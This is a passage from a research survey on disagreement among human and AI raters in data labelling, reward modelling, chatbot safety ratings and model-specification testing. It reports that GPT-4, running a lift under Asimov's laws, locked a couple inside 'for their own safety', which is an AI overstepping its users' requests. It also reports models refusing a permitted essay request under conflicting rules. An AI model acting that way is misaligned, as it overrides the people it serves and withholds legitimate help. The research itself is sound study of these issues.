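The results of these systems are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured different things.

| System | Reason to use the costlier rater | Costlier rater | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miranda | Human labels should improve the reward model | Crowd workers | Reward model's RewardBench score |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | The AI label conflicts with the reward model | People | Agreement with human labels, then chatbot quality judged by AI |
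| Xu, Lu and colleagues | The pair is unlike the training data | Slower AI judge | Agreement with benchmark answers, then chatbot quality judged by AI |
| Jung and colleagues | Simulated raters disagree | Stronger AI judges | Agreement with human preferences |
| Jain and colleagues | The AI's repeated verdicts disagree | Crowd workers | Factual accuracy |

Only the fact-checking study mainly tested whether statements were true. Agreement with people is the right measure if the aim is to learn what people like, but an AI judge that corrected a common misconception would score lower for it. Chatbot quality is closest to what developers want, but when an AI judge measures it, the result can reflect that judge's biases.

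### Divided people and unsure models

These systems rely on signals that are easy to confuse. People may disagree about a pair of responses because they want different things from a chatbot. Several models may give different labels because some lack a relevant fact. A single model may have low confidence in an answer that every person would find obvious.

Model disagreement and human disagreement overlap. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most on texts that also divided the students, so the paper proposes using disagreement among models to choose texts for human review. The link was weaker in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), where five people rated each chatbot reply. With the ratings reduced to two categories,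 a model judge scored 0.80 for agreement with the most common human rating when three or four people had chosen it, and 0.755 when only two had.

Predictions that look equally uncertain can need different remedies. Suppose a model predicts that people will split evenly over each of two pairs. Twenty people have already voted on the first pair and split 10–10, and nobody has voted on the second. Another vote would add much more information about the second pair than about the first.

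*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) presents a way to tell these cases apart. The method treats the model's prediction as equivalent to some number of earlier votes, and estimates that number from labels the project already has. In one experiment, a prediction was worth about five votes. At that weight, one new vote for A would move the estimated share of people who prefer A from 50% to 58% on the second pair, but only to 52% on the first. A project should therefore buy labels for pairs like the second, where a new vote changes the estimate more.

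Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. When the budget covered more labels for a tenth of the items, choosing those with the most uncertainty from lack of information removed 83% more error than choosing those with the highest total uncertainty. Sheng and colleagues had found a similar problem with vote entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as Lail's method, so a project with uneven numbers of votes per item could try that first.

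A model's stated confidence is unreliable. In another of Lail's experiments, a 2026 OpenAI model predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 15 when it had a detailed description, even though its predictions in the second case were almost perfect. Jung and colleagues also found that GPT-4's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at predicting whether people would agree with its preferences.

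Adding more AI judges doesn't always help either. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small labelled sample to check whether each extra judge adds information the others lack. On a large set of human votes between chatbot answers, a panel of seven matched people 61.9% of the time, slightly less than the best single judge at 62.6%. On LLMBar, a test that includes deliberately misleading answers, judges chosen for the type of question scored 73.3% with about half as many calls as the full panel, which scored 66.9%. Low confidence can show that a pair needs another judge, but the project team also has to know which judge would help.

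### Training on pairs that stay contested

Raters will still disagree on some pairs after every available rater has seen them. One option is to record how strongly each rater prefers an answer. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on such ratings make less confident predictions when the preference is slight. This is useful for close calls, but averaging the ratings would hide strong preferences in opposite directions, as with harm scores.

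Developers can also make the chatbot's training less sensitive to doubtful scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes methods that penalise or filter out answers whose scores are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, and uses the width of the range to steady training. These methods need no extra raters, but they don't help determine which answer is better.

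Pan and colleagues let the reward model ignore a set fraction of its training pairs, those whose labels conflict most with the labels of similar pairs. The method outperformed other methods on several tests. It works well for careless mistakes but can also discard a correct exception. If most of the data favours direct answers to medical questions, the one pair in which a pharmacist preferred a warning about stopping beta blockers could be among the first discarded.

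## Safety ratings when raters hold different values

Most of the systems described so far are built on the assumption that a disputed item has a right answer, which a more careful or better informed rater could find. That assumption is fair for diagnosing a tumour. But when raters disagree about how a chatbot should treat a racist question, an expert's ruling may simply replace many defensible opinions with one, which is the strongest objection to escalation. Similarly, crowd workers rarely resolved disputes that they blamed on subjectivity.

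### What an expert can settle

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for a developer to follow a rater's judgment. The rater may be standing in for the developer, applying the developer's preferences to cases its staff have no time to read. The rater may have evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or the rater may have authority, a right to a say in the decision as a member of a group that represents the public.

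A pharmacist has evidence about how fast a patient can stop a blood-pressure drug, but no special knowledge of whether adults are entitled to a blunt answer about their own medicine. Coyne argues that when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question, a rater's judgment isn't evidence of anything. The developer must then either decide for itself or let a representative group decide.

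On this view, an in-house expert who rules on a question of values is acting for the company. OpenAI's researchers were open about this when they trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model. Coyne quotes them as writing "we are aligning to our preferences".

### DICES and its 104 raters

Most labelling projects collect three to five labels per item, too few to show whether groups of people see an item differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more in *DICES Dataset*. Their main set contains 350 conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke a Google chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 other people in the United States to rate the chatbot's last reply in every conversation, then removed 19 of these raters for careless work.

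The remaining 104 raters were 57 women and 47 men. Twenty-five were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial, and nearly half belonged to Generation Z. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political opinions and breaches of company policy. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so two raters could reach that verdict for unrelated reasons. About 61% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

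In one conversation, the user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Sixty-one raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters found it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

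A project with three raters could therefore get either answer, depending on whom it hired. If it drew three of the Black raters at random, at least two would choose "unsafe" 79% of the time, compared with 29% for three of the White raters.

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, but most differences between groups were less simple. The researchers combined its ratings with those from a larger set of conversations, with 252 raters in total from the United States and India. When they held other characteristics constant, neither race nor gender had a clear effect, but some combinations did. The odds that an East Asian woman would call a reply unsafe were about half those for a White man, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a reply safe.

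In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. They divided agreement within the group by agreement with outsiders, so a ratio of 1 means that membership makes no difference. To rule out chance, they repeated the calculation after randomly shuffling the raters' demographic details. White men had the highest ratio in DICES, at 1.26. Among groups defined by race alone, Latine raters had the highest, at 1.14.

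Race and gender leave most individual differences unexplained. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) measured how closely each DICES rater's safety ratings tracked GPT-4's. Raters of the same race and gender often varied as much on this measure as the whole pool did. If a project hired one person to represent each group, its ratings would therefore depend heavily on which people it happened to hire.

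GPT-4 matched the average verdict better than most individual raters did. But when Movva and colleagues asked it which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe, its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences. A model judge can therefore be good at estimating average opinion and still be unable to identify which groups object, though newer models may do better.

### Three labels for one reply

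In another DICES conversation, a user asked "why are asian people so scrawny". The chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask, and asked why the user wanted to know. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) report in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* that 70 of the 104 raters called this reply safe. Google's trust and safety experts called it unsafe, citing bias about an inherited attribute.

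| Way of settling the label | Label | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | The 34 raters who did not choose "safe" |
| Expert ruling | Unsafe | The 70 raters who did |
| Recorded split | 67% safe, 33% unsafe or unsure | Whether the chatbot may reply this way |

Sending split votes to an expert would not settle the label reliably either, because the result would depend on which raters were drawn. Three raters drawn at random from the 104 would all choose "safe" about 30% of the time, and the reply would be labeled safe without the expert seeing the conversation. Nearly all the other draws would produce a split, and the expert would rule the reply unsafe.

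One expert labelled each DICES conversation and a pool of five others checked the label. The resulting label differed from the majority vote on 119 of the 350 conversations, or 34%. The experts were much stricter than the majority. They labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority had voted "safe", and the reverse was true for only 4%.

Some of this gap probably reflects real expertise. Wang and colleagues compared the reasons experts and raters gave for their verdicts. The two groups agreed fairly well on political opinions (a correlation of 0.70) and least on breaches of company policy (0.39). The experts help write the company's guidelines, so they would naturally apply them better than outsiders.

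The labels also diverged on sexist and religious content, where having written the guidelines gives the experts no obvious advantage. Wang and colleagues argue that raters may know more about such harms from their own lives. This is plausible, but the differences between topics could be chance, since most topics had few conversations. Wang and colleagues propose taking reference labels from experts for policy questions and from the crowd for broader ideas of safety. Coyne similarly recommends separate labelling processes for different qualities, such as factual accuracy and offensiveness.

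But the crowd's majority isn't obviously a better authority. Aroyo and colleagues recruited similar numbers of raters from several groups to compare the groups, not to represent the public. By Coyne's standard, these raters have no more right than the experts to decide what a chatbot may say. Majority rule also lets the larger side overrule the people a reply is about.

### How often a disputed preference is a mistake

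DICES conversations are deliberately provocative. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined more ordinary requests, using two sets of preference pairs that include each rater's vote. MultiPref, which Miranda also used, has four human raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Not counting ties and cases where every preference was slight, raters favoured different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

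The researchers read samples of these disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The request has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
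| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

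Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors played a part in 14% of disputed pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. At the 14% rate, an expert who reviewed all of the roughly 3,900 disputed MultiPref pairs would find errors in only about 550, and in many of the rest would be choosing between a long answer and a short one.

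These percentages are rough. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (a kappa of about 0.6). A pair that differs in length may also contain an error nobody noticed. Even so, the usual assumption that a dissenting preference is noise looks wrong for most of these pairs.

Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed. Using a small gap between the two answers' scores to identify divided pairs gave an AUC of 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority vote did not help.

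One reason is that a single score per answer cannot separate indifference from conflict, since two answers should score equally whether raters are all indifferent or evenly split between them. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer, where a large σ means that people would rate the answer very differently. They then ranked pairs by

|μ of A − μ of B| − λ(σ of A + σ of B)

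where λ is a constant that they tuned on separate data. Low values indicate a divided pair. Suppose both answers have an average score of 3 and λ is 1. If each spread is 0.3, the result is −0.6, and if each is 1.5, the result is −3. This raised the AUC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting which answer raters chose. A related model that predicted the full range of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These are clear improvements, but a trigger this weak would still miss many divided pairs.

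Model judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when people were divided (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). This matters for a developer with a cautious policy, such as refusing whenever some users would want a refusal. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public test of chatbots, and found 21 where the dispute was over whether to comply. On all 21, the test's model judge preferred the answer that complied. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability. This would keep the tests from penalising a legitimate policy, but the tests would no longer measure how chatbots handle divisive requests.

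### Training a model on the disagreement

A soft label is the simplest way to preserve a split between raters. The target for the reply about the lynching tree would be 59% unsafe. Estimating that share requires enough votes. With three raters, the share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the standard error is about 28 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 104 raters. A soft label also omits who voted which way, so it doesn't record the gap between Black and White raters.

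Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, train a network that converts each text into one shared set of features, then passes these to a separate output layer for each rater. During training, the loss for each text counts only the raters who labelled it. The trained model predicts how every rater would label a text, including raters who never saw it.

This helps when ordinary majority labels contradict each other even though every rater was consistent. That can happen if three raters who find a phrase hateful label one post, and three who don't find it hateful label another post with the same phrase. In one of the datasets, 18 people labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, but each post had only about three labels. The model can predict the other 15 votes, so that each post's majority is taken over the same 18 people.

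Davani and colleagues tested the method on hate speech and six emotions. It predicted majority labels at least as well as a model trained on those labels, and the spread of its predicted votes tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did. A project could use that spread to decide which posts to send to a human moderator, so the method can trigger escalation as well as replace it.

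A model that predicts each rater's labels works poorly for raters who label very little, because a few labels are not enough to learn a person's views. In GoEmotions, an emotion dataset, the 82 raters labelled from three to 4,800 texts each. The model also can't represent anyone who was never a rater. If the project then takes a majority of the predicted votes, the minority is still outvoted.

Gordon and colleagues (2022) replaced that final majority with a jury, in a method called jury learning. The developer specifies which groups should sit on the jury and in what proportions. A forum for women, for example, might fill most of the seats with women. The system models every rater and predicts the jurors' votes on each new comment. Coyne quotes Gordon and colleagues' justification, that "it is impossible to create a classifier that makes every user happy".

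Jury learning makes the choice of whose votes count explicit, but somebody still has to make it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advice, should decide how much weight each group gets. The method also requires personal details that many datasets lack, such as race, politics and religion. The jurors' votes are only predictions, which will be least reliable for groups with few raters.

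*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups raters by how they label, without using their personal details. The method calculates how often each pair of raters agreed on items both had labelled, corrects for chance, and puts raters with similar patterns in the same cluster. The majority label in each cluster becomes that cluster's label, and the model learns to predict each cluster's label separately. For a set of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, the method sorted 11 raters into clusters of three, three and five. Pooling labels within clusters reduces the computation needed and helps with raters who labelled few items.

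Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, clustering raters gave better results than using majority labels or a separate model for each rater. But Belay and colleagues scored the predictions against the majority vote, so the tests don't show how well the clusters preserve minority views. Two raters who shared only a few items could also land in the same cluster by chance, and the method doesn't distinguish raters with distinctive values from careless ones. When labels within a cluster are tied, another rater breaks the tie, which is a small form of escalation.

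### Decisions that people can contest

Defenders of escalation can reply that a chatbot still has to respond in some way when raters disagree. Sometimes it can satisfy both sides, for example by giving a short answer and offering more detail, and many of the style disputes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 could be handled this way. But a chatbot either plays along with the search for a lynching tree or does not. If the developer blocks replies that at least half of raters call unsafe, this reply is blocked, because 59% called it unsafe. If the cut-off is two thirds, the reply goes through. Whoever sets the cut-off is therefore deciding between the raters' values, probably without explaining the decision to anyone.

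When a decision comes with reasons, people can at least dispute them. The expert who objected to the reply about Asian people gave a reason, which was bias about an inherited attribute. A critic could answer that the bias was in the question and that the chatbot did not endorse it. A vote of 70 to 34 includes no reasons to dispute. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews disputed moderation decisions, also publishes its reasons.

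Another argument for an open ruling is that it makes clear who is responsible. Coyne suggests that it may be better for developers to remain plainly responsible for what their systems do, and warns against companies that present decisions as the public's while keeping control themselves. A developer would be doing this if it selected a jury, set the cut-off and then credited the result to "diverse raters".

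The reply is persuasive that a decision is needed, but it doesn't show that an expert should make it. Two research projects let users decide instead. Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) built Wikibench, which Wikipedia editors use to label examples for testing the site's moderation software. Editors judge, for instance, whether a change to an article is damaging. Wikibench keeps each editor's own label on record beside a shared label for the community's position, which editors can discuss and revise without having to reach consensus.

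A field study on Wikipedia produced data that captured agreement, lasting disagreement and uncertainty. Editors also refined the label definitions and helped decide which examples to include. The participants were editors who volunteered, so they knew the site's norms well. Newcomers, whose edits the software may wrongly flag, would have had less influence on the labels.

Fan and Zhang (2020) tested digital juries, in which ordinary users decide moderation cases. In one version, jurors voted without discussion, so they didn't need to reach consensus. In the other, they discussed the case first. The recruited jurors considered the process fairer than platforms' usual moderation but disagreed about whether verdicts should be binding or advisory. Their approval is useful evidence of legitimacy, although people who have just served on a jury may think better of it than someone whose post it removed.

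## Using disputed cases to rewrite the rules

When an expert or a jury settles a disputed label, the decision applies only to that item. If the raters disagreed because the instructions were unclear, they will disagree again on the next similar item. Some projects therefore treat a dispute as a fault in the instructions and use it to write a rule for later cases.

Two projects described earlier used disputed cases to help define labels. The retina specialists agreed on sharper boundaries between grades while arguing about photographs, and Revolt sorted disputed images into groups that a requester could use when writing a codebook. Newer projects aim mainly to produce written rules, and some apply this approach to the documents that govern how chatbots behave.

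### Adding facts or adding a rule

A new rule doesn't help raters who lack facts about the item. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separate ambiguity from disagreement by asking each rater for the lowest and highest score they would accept for an item, instead of a single score. The average width of these ranges measures how ambiguous the raters find the item, and the distance between the ranges shows whether the raters disagree.

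Wide ranges overlap easily by luck, so the disagreement score allows for chance. It is based on this comparison between two raters:

agreement = (share of the first range that lies inside the second) − (width of the second range)

Widths are fractions of the whole scale, and the second term is the overlap expected if the second range had a random position. Suppose two raters judge how toxic a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1 and choose 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.9. The second range covers 83% of the first, more than the 60% expected by chance, so the raters agree, but both are unsure. If they choose 0.1–0.2 and 0.7–0.8, both are confident and they disagree.

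An ambiguous item gets more context, such as the message a comment replied to. A disputed item goes to two or three new workers, who discuss it online and must propose a guideline for similar items before they can leave. The project adds the guideline to everyone's instructions.

Chen and Zhang tested this by having crowd workers rate 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. On the most ambiguous tenth of items, context narrowed the ranges by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. On the most disputed tenth, the new guidelines reduced the disagreement score by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

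A tenth of 50 items is only five, and items picked for their high scores tend to score lower when new people repeat the measurement. But adding context to the disputed items, or guidelines to the ambiguous ones, did not significantly lower the scores used to pick them. Matching the remedy to the problem therefore probably helped.

The remedies worked less well when the researchers applied them to every item. Context reduced ambiguity but slightly increased disagreement, and the guidelines had no significant effect on either. In a simulation with a remedy chosen for each item, average ambiguity and average disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

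The guidelines may not have generalized well because some were too narrow or too vague. One was that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic, which covers few comments. Another was that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but the next rater still has to decide what is condescending. Twenty workers received $20 each for the hour of discussion that produced the five toxicity guidelines, or $80 per guideline. That is good value only if each guideline settles disputes over many later comments.

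The researchers also told the workers that there was no single correct guideline and that any would do as long as it settled the dispute. This is reasonable for word similarity, which has no official definition. But a group that settled a medical question this way could write its own mistake into the codebook.

In August 2023, OpenAI described a process run by its policy experts. They labelled a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labelled the same examples using the company's written content policy. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, looked for unclear wording in the policy and amended it, then repeated the process. OpenAI said this shortened the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. But the experts had to label every example in the set, including those that GPT-4 got right.

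### Experts who explain the cases that divide models

Disagreement among several models can show experts where to look before they have labelled anything. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a project that classifies what tutors say in online mathematics lessons. The codebook has 29 labels, such as "giving hint", "encouraging" and "restating", and raters choose "none" if nothing fits.

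Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates finished the first version of the codebook in January 2026. Over the next six months they labelled more lessons independently, met weekly to resolve disagreements, and revised the codebook as they went. This produced a final codebook and 4,032 agreed labels, which later served as the test set.

The researchers then returned to the first codebook. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. The researchers measured disagreement on each utterance with the normalised vote entropy described earlier, and scored each label by the average entropy of the utterances that received votes for it. "Revoicing" and "restating" were among the four most disputed labels.

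The two experts helped to revise the first codebook in three ways, with one to two weeks between them:

- They edited a model's proposals. GPT-5.6 Sol read the disputed utterances and rewrote the codebook entries, and the experts accepted, rejected or changed its text for 12 labels.
- They answered questions. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for patterns in the disputes and wrote six questions on each of another 12 labels, such as how to tell a label from a similar one. The experts answered without seeing the utterances, and the model used their answers to revise the codebook.
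- They labelled disputed cases. Each expert labelled 60 utterances and gave a reason for every label, without seeing the models' votes. GPT-5.6 Sol turned these 120 decisions into new text for 24 labels.

To compare the codebooks, the researchers had the same six models label the test set with each one and combined the six labels.

| Codebook | Time per expert on the revision | Accuracy on the test set |
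|---|---|---|
| First version | None | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by the model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Model's proposals, edited by experts | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts' answers to questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts' labels and reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' final version | Six months of weekly work | 57.8% |

The codebook based on labels and reasons helped most with the labels that the models had disagreed on most often. It raised the F1 score on the ten most disputed labels from 0.30 to 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the experts' final version.

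Editing the model's proposals barely helped. When the researchers kept only the experts' edits and left the other entries as they were, accuracy fell to 52.0%. A likely reason is that the proposals were guesses about where the experts would draw each boundary. An expert reading a plausible definition may not notice that it puts a particular utterance on the wrong side unless they have to label that utterance themselves.

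An earlier test by He, Zhou and colleagues suggests that models could not have supplied these decisions. Two copies of GPT-4o debated 336 utterances on which the experts had at first disagreed, with each copy given one expert's original label. They reached the experts' eventual consensus on only 52%. Two automatic methods for improving instructions without expert labels also made the first codebook worse.

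### Three hours after six months

The experts did the shorter tasks after finishing the full project, so their reasons drew on what they had learned from it. Experts in a new project would not yet have debated what the labels mean. The result therefore does not show that three hours of work can replace six months. Each expert estimated spending about 300 hours on the full project, but that included labelling thousands of utterances, so it can't be compared directly with the time spent on a revision.

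The order of the tasks may also have affected the results. Both experts edited proposals first, answered questions next and labelled cases last, so they had the most practice by the time they used labelling, the best method. Labelling also changed twice as many entries as the experts edited by hand.

Writing style may also explain the gap between 64.9% and 57.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the better codebook for other models to read, while the experts wrote theirs over months of work on the data. A model might follow the first more easily even if both contained the same knowledge. Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the experts' final version in the style of its own could test this.

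With only two experts and one project, it is hard to tell how well the ranking of the three methods would apply to other work. Still, the gap between editing proposals and explaining cases is large, and the first method took nearly an hour of each expert's time and produced almost nothing.

Choosing cases by disagreement also left many errors unexamined. Even the ten labels with the least disagreement had an F1 of only 0.66 under the first codebook, so the models were often wrong about utterances on which they disagreed little. The experts saw few of these. The revised codebook raised that F1 to 0.73, which suggests that explanations of disputed cases helped somewhat with less disputed ones.

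### Stress-testing a model specification

A model specification is a developer's written rules for how its models should behave. It works like a codebook, but covers everything a user might ask. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in these specifications by generating requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user about to face a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The model must either follow the instruction or protect the business from a bad decision.

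The researchers randomly paired values from a list of more than 3,000 and had models write requests based on the pairs. They kept over 300,000 requests and collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores for each of the two values, and used the larger one as the request's disagreement score. More than 70,000 requests produced widely different answers. The approach resembles query by committee, but is meant to find bad rules instead of useful training examples.

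Three AI judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's full specification, the only detailed one public at the time. They marked each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and an answer failed if most of the judges marked it non-compliant or ambiguous. On 9.7% of the requests with high disagreement, all five models failed, compared with 0.7% of those with low disagreement.

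When five models try very different answers and none passes, the rules may leave no acceptable answer, so this is a better sign of a faulty rule than one model's failure. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found such conflicts between an instruction to assume that users have good intentions and restrictions on risky information. If a researcher asks for information that could also be misused, refusing breaks the instruction and answering breaks the restrictions.

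Disagreement is only a rough guide, however, because at least one of the five answers passed on about nine in ten of the high-disagreement requests. Some of the cases where all five failed may also reflect the judges' uncertainty, since an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure. When a flag from any one of the three judges counted as a failure, the share of these high-disagreement requests on which all five answers failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%.

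The judges agreed only moderately across 5,000 answers, with a kappa of 0.42, but their disagreements proved useful. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that would leave out evolution and climate change but still prepare the children for college, and the chatbot supplied one. The judge o3 rated the answer compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it left out two well-established theories.

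Both readings are defensible, because the accuracy rule left unclear whether an omission can break it. A developer could fix this by adding a sentence that either lets users choose which true material they want or requires the chatbot to mention what is missing. The dispute does not show which sentence to write, because that depends on how far OpenAI wants parents' choices to outweigh a child's exposure to standard science, which is a question of values.

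Some faults in a specification produce no disagreement between models. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers regard this as a case where the specification's rules on accuracy conflict with its promise to present any point on the spectrum of opinion. Since every model refused, a search for disagreement would have missed the conflict.

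### Borrowing methods from the courts

Lawyers have long had to apply general rules to cases nobody foresaw. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. They told GPT-4 to operate a lift under these laws during a deadly epidemic. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in for their own safety. Later it let them out under the same law, reasoning that keeping them inside might do more harm.

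The same difficulty arises in constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges a chatbot's answers against written principles. If the model counts only physical injury as "harm" in one case but also counts hurt feelings in the next, the chatbot learns from inconsistent judgments.

To measure this, the researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into requirements and had five open models judge whether answers in real conversations met them. For 20 of the 56, at least one judge disagreed with the others on more than half the conversations, and for two of those 20, on over 85%. One of these two required the answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

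Rewording the principles probably caused part of this disagreement, because it replaced the question of which of two answers is better with the question of whether one answer meets a standard. Judges could easily disagree, for example, about whether help with a spreadsheet indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

One of the researchers' remedies leaves the rule unchanged and tells every judge how to interpret it. They wrote 12 instructions based on principles that courts use to interpret statutes. One tells the judges to read the rule narrowly, another tells them to read it broadly, and the other ten are more specific. The researchers tested the instructions on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. The judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had none of these instructions. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported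 assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other remedy rewrites the rule, as a government agency does when it turns a vague law into detailed regulations. One model judges each case 12 times, once under each reading instruction, and another model edits the rule to reduce the disagreement among the 12 verdicts. The general aim is to find the set of rules C that minimises

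(largest D over all cases) + λΩ

where D is the entropy of the verdicts on a case, Ω is a penalty for undesirable rules, such as very long ones or ones far from the original wording, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. He, Nadeem and colleagues report that both remedies made verdicts significantly more consistent.

D measures only consistency. A rule that every answer satisfies would bring D to zero, and so would a rule that all the judges misread in the same way. The penalty can keep the new wording close to the old, but it doesn't measure whether the verdicts are the ones the drafters wanted. In the tutoring project, by contrast, the researchers could check each new codebook against thousands of expert labels.

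### Agreement on the wrong answer

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) shows how far agreement and accuracy can diverge. In the study, models sort the conditions in a rule into those a simple program could check and those that need judgment. Suppose a firm must disclose any material conflict of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is material. An AI system that enforces rules has to make this distinction before it can decide which questions to escalate.

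Four models sorted 231 conditions from the European Union's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers. They disagreed on 65% of the conditions from the Act and 52% of those from FINRA. Rhodes then gave them fuller instructions, with a step-by-step procedure, rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. Disagreement fell to 34% for the Act and 32% for FINRA.

The fuller instructions turned 71 disputed conditions into unanimous ones. The models' shared answer was right on 41 of these (57.7%), while always answering that a program could do the check would have been right on 74.6%. In 29 of the 30 errors, the models chose "needs judgment", so the fuller instructions had produced agreement mostly by making the models more likely to choose that answer.

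The fuller instructions made the labels somewhat more accurate. On the 71 disputed conditions, the labels were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for a majority vote under the original instructions. Rhodes describes the models as moving away from the answer and compares the 57.7% with their 88.8% accuracy on conditions where they had agreed from the start. That comparison is unfair because those conditions were easier.

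The change removes the disagreement that would have prompted a review. Before the change, a project that reviewed every split vote would have sent all 71 conditions to an expert, and an expert who was right 95% of the time would have left about four wrong. After the change, the models agree, so nothing triggers a review and 30 wrong labels stay in the data.

The choice of examples had a surprisingly large effect. When Rhodes replaced the eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones, the new unanimous answers were right 75.9% of the time. The two sets also settled partly different conditions. An author who tried only one set could not have known whether it was the better one.

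The fuller instructions did not reduce disagreement on the 73 conditions that Rhodes took from the rules of an AI system that handles credit. They settled 12 disputes but created 12 new ones, so the models still disagreed on a third of the conditions.

A model supplied the reference labels for the regulations, so some of the 30 "errors" may be correct. The four models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were old by late 2026. Most of the errors were also of the safer kind, asking for judgment where a program would do, which wastes money but doesn't let a violation through. Even so, a team that judged its new rules only by the fall in disagreement would have counted all 71 conditions as successes.

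The tutoring project suggests a better way. Its new rules came from experts' decisions on disputed cases, and the researchers tested them on separate cases with known labels. A team with few expert labels could at least set some aside for testing. It could also repeat the random audit of unanimous items after every rule change, because old disputes are most likely to go unnoticed then.

### Disputes worth leaving open

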